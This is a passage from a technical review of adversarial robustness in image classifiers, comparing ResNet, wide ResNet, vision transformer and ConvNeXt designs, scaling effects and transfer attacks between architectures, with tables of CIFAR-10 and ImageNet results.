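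| Block | CIFAR-10 accuracy, 40-step Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|
| Basic | 54.5% |
| Bottleneck | 55.1% |
| With parallel groups | 55.5% |
| With hierarchical convolution | 56.9% |
| With SE and a skip connection | 57.8% |

The total gain of 3.3 points therefore requires no extra compute. The plain bottleneck's advantage depends on size, since the basic block did better in smaller networks.

Huang, Lu and colleagues trained networks with 343 combinations of stage depths and 512 combinations of stage widths. The rank correlation with robustness was 0.56 for depth and 0.22 for width. Ignoring ties, 0.56 means that the deeper of two networks was more robust in about 78% of pairs. That is a clear relationship, although they report no substantial correlation between either property and robustness.

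The most robust networks again had a small last stage. On average, the depths of their three stages were in the ratio 2:2:1 and the widths were in the ratio 2:2.5:1. For a fixed amount of computation, robust accuracy was highest when the ratio of the total number of blocks to the sum of the three width factors was 7:3. Making the network deeper and narrower than this quickly reduced robustness.

The ratio compares blocks with width factors, which are different units, so 70% is not the share of computation that goes to depth. Doubling the number of blocks roughly doubles the computation, while doubling the width quadruples it. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and width factors that add up to 30. With about the same computation, a network that follows the rule has 35 blocks and width factors of 5, 7 and 3.

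RobustResNets combine this rule with the new block. The next table compares them with standard WRNs on CIFAR-10, all trained with TRADES. Compute is in billions of operations per image.

| Approximate cost | Standard network | Parameters (millions) | AutoAttack | RobustResNet | Parameters (millions) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 51.7% | A1 | 19.2 | 54.4% |
| 10 | WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 52.0% | A2 | 39.0 | 55.5% |
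| 20 | WRN-46-14 | 128 | 52.6% | A3 | 75.9 | 55.8% |
| 40 | WRN-70-16 | 267 | 52.8% | A4 | 147 | 56.3% |

RobustResNets' gains of 2.8 to 3.5 points over standard networks hold under AutoAttack, with nearly equal compute and little more than half the parameters. The smallest RobustResNet beats the largest standard network.

It is less certain that these gains would remain if the standard WRNs were tuned equally well. The WRN-34-10 that Wu and colleagues trained with an adjusted λ reached 54.7%, slightly more than RobustResNet-A1. The two figures are not directly comparable because the training schedules differ, but they suggest that standard WRNs have more to gain from tuning than the table implies.

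Better training also narrows the gap. With stronger training but no extra images, RobustResNet-A4 reached 61.1% under AutoAttack, only 1 percentage point more than the best WRN-70-16 at the time. With 500,000 extra images, the small RobustResNet-A1 had the best result, 63.7%.

### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet to test one design choice at a time. They started from ResNet-50, which has about 26 million parameters and four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. They trained against a one-step attack for speed, then tested with ten-step PGD at ε = 4. The figure for image patches comes from the same group's *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023).

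| Single change to ResNet-50 | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| None | 30.4% |
| 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks per stage | 33.3% |
| First layers shrink the picture later | 33.1% |
| First layer cuts the picture into 4×4 patches | 31.7% |
| 5×5 kernels (46 million parameters) | 32.8% |
| 7×7 kernels (76 million parameters) | 34.7% |
| Kernels spread out to skip every other position | 28.4% |
| SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU | 34.1% |
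| SiLU with learned parameters | 33.8% |
| SE | 32.6% |

The smaller last stage works on ImageNet too. But the new arrangement has 27 blocks instead of 16, and at ResNet-50's widths it needs about 60% more computation for the same number of parameters. This comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with equal computation.

*Robust Principles* also supports deeper, narrower networks. It measures width relative to depth by dividing the number of channels in each stage by the number of blocks, then averaging the result over all stages but the last. The most robust networks had averages between 7.5 and 13.5, compared with 32 for ResNet-50. Networks that were too deep and narrow trained unstably. Some learned to resist only the one-step attack used in training, so the training method may be partly responsible for this limit.

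Larger kernels do well in the table mainly because they add parameters. When Peng and colleagues enlarged an improved network from 26 to 46 million parameters in three ways, extra depth gave 42.1% accuracy, extra width 41.4% and larger kernels 41.0%. When they went from 46 to 104 million parameters, extra width gave 43.8%, extra depth 43.1% and larger kernels 40.7%.

Other findings from small images don't transfer as well. On CIFAR-10, Huang, Lu and colleagues found that standard SE, without the added skip connection, lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Peng and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results to SE's reduction ratio, which sets how much the module compresses channel information. The ratio was 16 in the CIFAR-10 test and 4 in the ImageNet test. But when Peng and colleagues varied the ratio on a WRN, SE became harmful only above 32, so the ratio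 can't be the whole explanation.

How much SiLU helps depends on the training method as well as the dataset. On CIFAR-10, smooth functions mostly did no better than ReLU under basic adversarial training, but SiLU helped under a stronger method.

*Robust Principles* combines the changes to depth, width, first layers, SE and activation. Its three ImageNet networks have the same results as the three in *RobArch*, so the two papers don't provide independent confirmation. After full PGD training, accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4 was as follows:

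| Original network | Parameters, original and redesigned (millions) | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 and 26 | 35.0% | 44.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 45 and 46 | 39.8% | 46.3% |
| WRN-101-2 | 127 and 104 | 42.0% | 48.9% |

Higher accuracy on unaltered images explains only part of the gain. AutoAttack made ResNet-50 misclassify 45% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 37% for the redesigned version.

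The same principles helped less on CIFAR-10, and the benefit shrank as training data grew. For WRN-70-16, the AutoAttack gain was 1.9 points with the original images, 1.3 with a million generated images added and 0.4 with 50 million. The ImageNet networks trained without generated images, so their larger gains might also shrink if such images were added.

### Robust designs without adversarial training

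*NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) searched for convolutional designs that resist attack after ordinary training. The search program made random changes to a network's layers and connections, trained each new version for up to 30 minutes, and kept the best by a score combining ordinary accuracy with accuracy under FGSM. It started from an existing design, NSGA-Net, and evaluated 400 candidates in each of five runs.

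After longer ordinary training, the winner classified 93.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At ε = 8, 47.9% of those correct answers stayed correct under FGSM, but only 0.1% did under 20-step PGD. The search had found a network on which a single gradient step often fails to find adversarial examples, even though they exist nearby for almost every image. Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM because a stronger attack would have driven every candidate's accuracy close to zero, leaving the search no basis for choosing between them. PGD at a smaller ε might have separated the candidates without favoring networks that resist only single-step attacks.

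Even after adversarial training, the new design's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 34.0%, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net, which has an eighth as many parameters. Both networks used the same training settings, which may have suited the smaller one better. The new design did better against ℓ2 attacks, which left 71% of its correct classifications unchanged, compared with 61% for NSGA-Net.

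Another approach keeps the design unchanged but skips some of its blocks at random during training. Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed (2025), in *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks*, applied it to a small 12-block vision transformer, which, like a ResNet, has skip connections that let the signal bypass a missing block. They skipped later blocks more often to limit the growth of the Lipschitz constant with depth. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8 rose from 28.5% to 31.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed near 91%.

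The measurements don't support the proposed mechanism. The network's average sensitivity to small perturbations was 0.0119 with the new method and 0.0111 without it. The derivation also swaps the probabilities of keeping and skipping a block, and the formula for the last block gives a skipping rate of 30%, not the 10% stated in the paper.

The baseline is also puzzling. Nayal and colleagues describe no adversarial training, yet their unmodified network kept 28.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues kept less than 4% under PGD at the same ε. Unless the paper leaves a training step unreported, the attack probably missed many adversarial examples, which could explain a gain of 2.6 points.

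## Transformers and convolutional networks compared

After adversarial training, vision transformers and convolutional networks of similar size usually differ in robustness by only a few percentage points, and neither family leads consistently. Early tests had suggested that transformers were much harder to attack.

### How a vision transformer differs

ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, cuts a 224×224 picture into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. A single linear step turns the 768 values in each patch into a vector, and the vectors then pass through a stack of identical blocks. In each block, self-attention replaces the vector for patch i with a weighted sum over all patches:

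yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

The query q, key k and value v are learned linear functions of each patch's vector, and d is the dimension of q and k. Each patch's output gives the most weight to the values of the patches whose keys best match its query.

Self-attention could affect an attack in two ways. A change in one corner of the picture can reach every patch in the first block, whereas a 3×3 convolution passes it only to neighbouring positions. The attention weights aᵢⱼ also depend on the picture, unlike the weights of a convolution, so a perturbation changes both the information that patches pass on and how much each patch counts.

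Besides self-attention, transformers also differ from ResNets in their normalisation and activation functions. They use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation, rescaling the vector at each position by its own mean and standard deviation. Their usual activation function is GELU, which multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU resembles ReLU but has no kink at zero, so its gradient changes smoothly.

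Two newer designs combine features of both families. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that first divides the image into 4×4 patches and uses layer normalisation and GELU. Swin is a transformer that also starts with 4×4 patches, but it applies self-attention within small windows and lowers the resolution in stages, as a ResNet does.

### A lead at a quarter of a grey level

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, ran untargeted attacks on publicly available, ordinarily trained ImageNet networks, using 1,000 test pictures. These are some of the accuracies under AutoAttack, with the perturbation sizes converted to grey levels:

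| Network | First step | Unaltered | ε ≈ 0.26 | ε ≈ 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 16×16 patches | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 16×16 patches | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 16×16 patches | 79.2% | 46.6% | 8.5% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 16×16 patches | 73.8% | 34.5% | 3.8% |
| ViT-B/16-Res | ResNet layers | 84.0% | 27.7% | 0.9% |
| Swin-S | 4×4 patches | 81.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 4×4 patches | 82.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
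| ResNet50-32x4d | Convolution | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| VGG-16 | Convolution | 71.6% | 16.7% | 0.5% |

ViT-S and ResNet50-32x4d are equally accurate on unaltered images, but ViT-S was 35 percentage points more accurate when the attack could change each pixel by about a quarter of a grey level. At 2.6 grey levels, no network in the study classified more than 0.1% of images correctly. ViT-S therefore has an advantage only against attacks well below the usual ImageNet budget of 4 grey levels.

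Self-attention explains the lead poorly, although Shao and colleagues attribute it to transformers. Swin-S uses self-attention and did worse than VGG-16, while MLP-Mixer, which mixes patches with fixed learned weights instead, did better than every convolutional network. The results fit the network's first step more closely than its use of self-attention. Every network that cut the picture directly into 16×16 patches kept at least 34.5%, and no other network kept more than 27.7%.

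Training also mattered. A ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, kept 59.8% at the smallest ε. That is 20 points more than the ViT-B/16 in the table, although the two also differed in pre-training. Depth had no clear effect. The three ViTs have 8, 12 and 24 blocks, and the 12-block model was the weakest at both perturbation sizes.

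The choice of attack changed the ranking. Under 40-step PGD at the smallest ε, Swin-S kept 40.0% and ConvNeXt-S 42.4%, both far more than under AutoAttack. ViT-S fell only from 55.4% under PGD to 48.1% under AutoAttack. Under PGD, Swin-S ranked well above ResNet50-32x4d, which kept 28.2%, but under AutoAttack it ranked below.

To avoid relying on an attack at all, Shao and colleagues also used randomised smoothing. This method adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common prediction. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the top two classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

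R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the smoothed prediction. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is about 0.32.

At a radius of 0.5, which is about a third of a grey level when spread evenly over the picture, the method certified correct predictions for 39.7% of pictures with ViT-S, 34.8% with ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% with ResNet-50. Failed attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead. However, the method needs a second network to remove the noise before classification, and this worked less well for ResNet-50, which classified only 47.8% of the denoised pictures correctly, compared with 64.8% for ViT-S.

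### Coarse and fine patterns

The explanation that Shao and colleagues propose is that transformers rely less on high frequencies, the fine patterns that change within a few pixels. To test it, they made a perturbation with PGD, split it into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, removed some of them and added the rest to the picture. These are the accuracies for perturbations made at ε ≈ 2.6:

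| Network | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 59.8% | 40.4% | 1.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 76.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

The high-frequency part of the perturbation alone was enough to fool the convolutional networks on nearly every picture, but the plain ViTs still classified at least a third of the pictures correctly. Putting ResNet layers in front of the transformer removed most of that resistance, which supports the idea that the first layers determine which frequencies a network depends on.

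The pattern reverses in the low-frequency column, where ConvNeXt-S lost 6 points of accuracy and ViT-B lost 20. The two networks are therefore vulnerable partly in different frequency ranges. An attacker with access to the network can use both ranges, and the full perturbation defeated all five networks.

The low-frequency filter keeps 32×32 of the 224×224 components (2%), while the high-frequency filter keeps 192×192 (73%), so comparing networks within a column is safer than comparing the columns. Because the filter was applied after the attack, the results also do not show how well a network would resist a perturbation designed from the start to use only one frequency range.

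### Matching size and activation function

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared large transformers with small convolutional networks and trained them differently. They compared ResNet-50, which has 25 million parameters, with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and the two reached almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S.

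After ordinary training, DeiT-S was still slightly ahead under AutoAttack at ε ≈ 0.26, with 22.1% accuracy against 17.8%. At ε = 4, the accuracy of both models fell to zero.

Adversarial training at ε = 4, with one PGD step per picture, gave these results:

| Network | Activation | Unaltered | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
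| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

Changing only the activation function closed a 9-point gap. Bai and colleagues suggest that ReLU's kink weakens adversarial training because the attack in each training step depends on accurate gradients.

The size of this gain may be specific to one-step training. Peng and colleagues trained a ReLU version of ResNet-50 with full PGD, and it reached 35.0%, nearly the same as the GELU version here. Either way, the original gap did not come from self-attention.

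The training recipes did not fully match. ResNet-50 kept its usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, and used no strong data augmentation. DeiT-S used the AdamW optimiser and heavy augmentation, which distorts training images and blends them together. When Bai and colleagues swapped the recipes, ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW and was unstable with heavy augmentation, while DeiT-S's accuracy under PGD fell by 8.4 points.

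Even with its own training recipe, DeiT-S at first reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. An early comparison could therefore have made transformers look unsuited to adversarial training only because the training had failed.

Augmentation also explained a large difference under an attack that pasted up to four textured patches over as much as 10% of the picture. The ordinarily trained DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, but training ResNet-50 with two of the transformer's augmentation methods raised its accuracy to 52.4%.

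### Is identical training fair?

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, criticised this kind of matching. They argued that shortening DeiT's training and removing some of its regularisation made it perform well below its potential, so the comparison was of limited use for choosing the best network. They kept each family's own training recipe and compared ViT and Swin with ConvNeXt and BiT, a family of large ResNets.

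They also warned against measuring a model's size by its parameter count. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 both have about 305 million parameters, but ViT-L/16 uses smaller patches and needs 61 billion operations per image instead of 15 billion.

The tests covered unusual images and the reliability of the networks' confidence, but not adversarial perturbations. Neither type of network was clearly better. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, the largest ConvNeXt classified 61.1% correctly, Swin-L 59.5% and ViT-L 47.1%.

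Pinto and colleagues joined handwritten digits to more complex CIFAR-10 pictures and trained networks to sort the combined images into two classes. Either half was enough to identify the class. Every network's accuracy fell to about 50% when they randomly replaced the digit, but stayed above 95% when they replaced the CIFAR-10 picture. The transformers had relied on the simpler clue, as the convolutional networks had, even though self-attention gave them access to the whole image.

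### Replacing self-attention with convolution

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) tested this more directly in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They trained ConvNeXt-T, ViT-S and an intermediate design, isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has the same 16×16 patches and uniform layout as ViT-S but uses convolutions instead of self-attention. It has 22.3 million parameters, close to ViT-S's 22.1 million.

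They also replaced the first step of each network, which normally cuts the image into patches all at once, with a convolutional stem that shrinks the image gradually through several small convolutions. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 4, and each row adds one change to the training in the row above.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T with stem | Isotropic with stem | ViT-S with stem |
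|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 31.7% | 31.8% | 37.6% | 33.5% | 34.4% |
| Start from ordinarily trained weights | 41.6% | 38.9% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 41.8% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 38.5% | 39.2% | 47.5% | 42.1% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 44.2% | 44.0% | 49.5% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

Without the new convolutional stem, isotropic ConvNeXt-S and ViT-S are within 0.7 points of each other in every row, so replacing self-attention with convolution made almost no difference. With the stem, ViT-S leads by 0.9 to 2.5 points, so self-attention may help a little when the stem is convolutional.

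Training had a much larger effect. Robust accuracy rose by 11 to 14 points in all six networks from the first row to the last. Training also changed the ranking. With convolutional stems, ViT-S was 3.2 points behind ConvNeXt-T in the first row, 2.1 ahead in the second and 1.4 behind in the last, so someone who stopped after the second row would have concluded that transformers were more robust.

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) had reported that weak augmentation worked much better for adversarially trained transformers. Singh and colleagues could use heavy augmentation from the beginning (third row) because their networks started from ordinarily trained weights (second row). When they started from random weights, even their ConvNeXt failed to train with heavy augmentation.

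The gap was similar in larger networks. After 250 epochs of training with convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-B reached 56.1% under AutoAttack and ViT-B reached 54.7%. Both have just under 90 million parameters, and ConvNeXt-B needs about 11% less computation. In another group's comparison, also cited by Singh and colleagues, Swin-B reached 56.2% and a standard ConvNeXt-B reached 55.8%. With a test set of 5,000 images, chance alone could easily produce this 0.4-point difference.

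ViT-B was more robust than ConvNeXt-B to types of attack not used in training. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, ViT-B kept 56.3% accuracy and ConvNeXt-B kept 49.1%. With an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes, ViT-B kept 32.1% and ConvNeXt-B kept 23.3%.

The convolutional stem had an even larger effect against these unfamiliar attacks. In ConvNeXt-T after 300 epochs, it raised ℓ∞ accuracy by only 0.9 points but ℓ2 accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4%. Singh and colleagues do not know why, and the result is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for large patches. Shao and colleagues found that convolutional layers in front of a transformer made it easier to fool, whereas here they made it more robust. The difference is that the networks here had adversarial training, which penalises reliance on fragile fine patterns.

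Input resolution can also distort such comparisons. Testing ConvNeXt-B at 256 pixels per side instead of the 224 it was trained at raised robust accuracy at ε = 4 from 56.1% to 57.3%, even though the attacker could change 31% more values. At ε = 8, raising the resolution to 320 pixels lowered robust accuracy from 30.4% to 27.9%. Higher resolution improves recognition but also strengthens the attack, and which effect is larger depends on ε.

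### Four robust classifiers at ε = 4

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report results for four strong ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. All four were trained with three PGD steps at ε = 4, and all the accuracies come from the same 1,000 images. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the share of correct classifications that AutoAttack turned into errors.

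| Network | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 41% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 24% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 22% |

The models' robustness ranking follows their size more closely than whether they are transformers or convolutional networks. ResNet-101 is the smallest of the four and was trained on a shorter schedule with stochastic gradient descent, while the other three were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation. These differences could explain why ResNet-101 scored 7.5 points below ViT-B, so the gap does not show that transformers are more robust.

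ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are the only well-matched pair. Swin-L, the transformer, leads by 2.2 points under AutoAttack, but each accuracy was measured on 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so some or all of the lead could be chance. In tests by Singh and colleagues, however, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B beat the transformer ViT-B by 4.3 points after 50 epochs with standard stems, and by 1.5 points after 250 epochs with convolutional stems.

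Neither transformers nor convolutional networks classified images the way people do. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures that two of the networks confidently classified differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network matched people's choices about half the time, which is no better than guessing, while the majority choice of other participants matched them about 85% of the time.

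### Fine-tuning and unrestricted changes

Most users adapt a network pre-trained on a large dataset to a smaller task rather than train one from scratch. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pre-trained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters. Its experiments adapted each network to six datasets, using two forms of adversarial training and three fine-tuning schedules, for a total of 1,440 combinations. The attack used during training had ten steps at ε = 4.

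Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, and hybrids of convolution and attention also looked promising. When computing time for fine-tuning was limited, networks that already had adversarial training were the best starting point.

The study tuned the training settings for every combination, which answers much of the objection that a shared recipe favours one family. But its overall measure of robustness includes ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and common faults such as blur and noise, as well as iterative attacks at the trained ε. Its finding in favour of convolution also contrasts with the results of Singh and colleagues, whose transformers were more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Small datasets may favour convolutional networks, since their design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related.

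Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, looked instead at data and size. They tested 36 networks of many designs, including ViT, Swin, ResNet and ConvNeXt, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. Their six groups of attacks were:

- random perturbations
- two types of geometric mask laid over the picture
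- manipulations using objects from COCO, another image dataset
- corruptions such as noise and blur
- changes of artistic style.

None of these attacks used gradients or had a limit on the size of the change. The average attack success rate, in percent, followed

success rate = 55.5 − 3.16 log₁₀(number of training pictures)

Each tenfold increase in data is associated with a fall of about 3.2 points. The formula predicts a fall from 36% to 23% between the smallest training set and the largest. A separate fit gives 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

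These two gains do not simply add up, because networks trained on more data also tended to be larger (a correlation of 0.59), so each fit includes some of the other factor's effect. Data quality also mattered. DINOv2-G, a transformer trained without labels on a carefully selected dataset, had the lowest attack success rate at 10.3%, slightly lower than the rates for two networks trained on about 155 times as much data.

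The formula does not cover small iterative perturbations. Bai and colleagues found that AutoAttack at ε = 4 reduced the accuracy of both their normally trained networks to zero. Shao and colleagues found that pre-training on far more images did not help. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on 940 million images kept 8.1% accuracy at ε ≈ 0.26, compared with 13.2% for a similar network trained on ImageNet alone.

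### Scale without a change of family

Larger networks and more data have brought large gains under adversarial training. Wang trained ViT-g, a billion-parameter transformer, on more than a billion captioned images, and it reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at ε = 4. The smaller ViT-B that Singh and colleagues trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images reached 54.7%, so scaling up the transformer and its training data added about 16 points.

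To keep the computation manageable, most of the training used small images and weak attacks. Wang's released models first processed 5.12 billion samples at 84 pixels per side, then 38 million at 224 pixels and 6 million at 336. In a smaller test with ViT-B, starting at 112 pixels instead of 224 cut computation by 75% and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2 points. Without the short final stage at full resolution, accuracy fell from 52.5% to 39.3%.

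The captions served as labels. A separate, fixed network turned each caption into a vector, and the transformer learned to produce a matching vector for the attacked image.

Increasing size alone seems to help less at this scale. ViT-H, with about 630 million parameters and the same data and schedule, reached 69.8%, only 1.2 points less than ViT-g. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a slightly higher 71.5% on ImageNet in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, using larger networks and generated images.

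On CIFAR-10, scale has helped convolutional networks in the same way. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* fits the loss of wide ResNets with N parameters and D training pictures as

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. B and E both fall as the synthetic pictures become more realistic. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger network means fewer pictures. With high-quality pictures, the best N grows as the 0.48th power of the computation and the best D as the 0.52nd power. With a hundred times the computation, the network should therefore be about 9 times as large and the dataset about 11 times as large.

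By this rule, the previous CIFAR-10 record holder was too large for its training budget. It had 70 layers, a width factor of 16 and 267 million parameters, and reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8. A network with 82 layers, a width factor of 8 and 79 million parameters reached 71.6% with the same computation. The smaller network is also deeper and narrower, which tends to help wide ResNets, so a better balance of size and data may not explain the whole gain.

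The 94-layer wide ResNet that led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026, with 73.7%, came from the same work. It has a width factor of 16 and, judging by the shallower versions, roughly 365 million parameters. It was trained on 500 million samples. The choice of synthetic data may account for part of such scores. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) reports that training on only the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test images can give about the same robustness as training on the full set.

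Transformers have not overtaken wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, where images are small and there is little original training data. The gap may depend more on the data than on the architecture. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned robust ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B reached 58.2% at ε = 8, close to the 57.6% reached by XCiT-L, a comparable transformer.

The corresponding test on ImageNet would be to train a billion-parameter ConvNeXt on the same images as ViT-g. Without that test, the 71.0% result is strong evidence that scale improves robustness, but not that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks.

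## Attacks carried from one architecture to another

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the perturbation on a substitute network and tries it on the victim. The substitute's architecture family usually affects the attack's success much more than its depth does. Perturbations made on one ResNet fool most other ResNets, deeper or shallower, but often fail on networks of a different design. The strongest recent attacks have made this difference much smaller.

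### Why a perturbation loses strength on another network

An iterative attack changes each pixel value in the direction given by the sign of the substitute model's gradient. The change helps the attack on the victim model only if the victim's gradient has the same sign there. Suppose the signs agree for 60% of the pixel values and disagree for 40%, and all the values matter equally. The harmful changes would cancel two-thirds of the helpful ones, leaving 20% of the effect of a direct attack on the victim.

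If a direct attack narrows the gap by 1.5 logits per grey level, as in the earlier example, the transferred perturbation narrows it by only 0.3. At that rate, it takes 10 grey levels to push the victim into its nearest wrong class, say 3 logits behind the true one, and 40 to reach a chosen class 12 logits behind. A targeted attack also fails if the victim makes a different mistake from the substitute, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any mistake.

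Recomputing the gradient at each step can make an attack transfer less well. Each step adapts the perturbation to the substitute network's weights, so it may come to depend on details that another network lacks. Kurakin and colleagues suggested this overfitting as a possible explanation for their transfer results but did not test it.

### Transfer between Inception networks

Their experiment used four separately trained networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third v3 with the ELU activation function instead of ReLU, and Inception v4. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures on each network. They kept those that the substitute classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, then counted how many of these the victim misclassified. These are the transfer rates at ε = 16:

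| Attack | Between the two v3 copies | Between v3 and v3 with ELU | From v3 to v4 | From v4 to v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56–58% | 56–59% | 47–51% | 50–54% |
| Basic iterative | 41–46% | 40–45% | 30–33% | 35–39% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 13–15% | 11–13% | 9–10% | 12–13% |

Transfer here means any misclassification. Even for the least-likely-class attack, the victim did not have to predict the attacker's chosen class.

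Changing the activation function made almost no difference to the rates, but changing from Inception v3 to v4 lowered them. Inception v4 is deeper, but it also has different modules and higher accuracy, so the drop can't be attributed to depth.

FGSM's advantage over the basic iterative attack is smaller than it appears in the table, because FGSM fooled the substitute on fewer pictures, and these were probably easier to attack on any network. Over all 1,000 pictures, the second v3 copy's error rate was 52% under FGSM and 50–51% under the basic attack. FGSM did better on a stricter measure, pushing the true class out of the victim's top five for 28–29% of pictures, compared with 17–19% for the basic attack.

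The least-likely-class attack transferred poorly on every measure. It raised the victim's error rate from about 22% on unaltered images to 32–35%. Some of the 13–15% in the table may therefore be errors the victim would have made anyway.

Results from later experiments conflict on whether iteration hurts transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked a ResNet-50 at ε = 16. Going from FGSM to ten steps of I-FGSM raised success on ResNet-50 from 49% to nearly 100%, but lowered transfer success on VGG-16 from 55% to 37%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, found that ten steps of PGD transferred better than FGSM from DenseNet-201 to all six victims, with success on ResNet-152 rising from 39% to 60%. Both groups used similar step sizes, so the cause of the conflict is unclear.

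Adding momentum reduces the overfitting. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attack follows a running total:

gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

Here μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. Directions that persist from step to step add up, while those that keep changing tend to cancel. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, momentum raised the attack's success rate on VGG-16 from 37% to 58% without lowering it on the substitute.

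A larger perturbation also helps attacks transfer. When Kurakin and colleagues raised ε from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the substitute model grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the victim model grew by more than 20%.

### Depth and family in 306 pairs

Su and colleagues measured untargeted transfer between their 18 ImageNet networks as the share of all attacked pictures that the victim network misclassified. For targeted attacks, they counted a success if the target class was among the victim's top five predictions. Even with this lenient rule, targeted attacks transferred far less often than untargeted ones.

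With untargeted I-FGSM, transfer between different depths of the same family was close to 100% for the VGGs, ResNets and DenseNets, but transfer to other families was often much lower. These figures are for ε = 0.3 on a 0–1 pixel scale, or about 76 grey levels, a change people would easily see. At about 26 and 51 grey levels the rates were lower, but perturbations still transferred more easily within a family.

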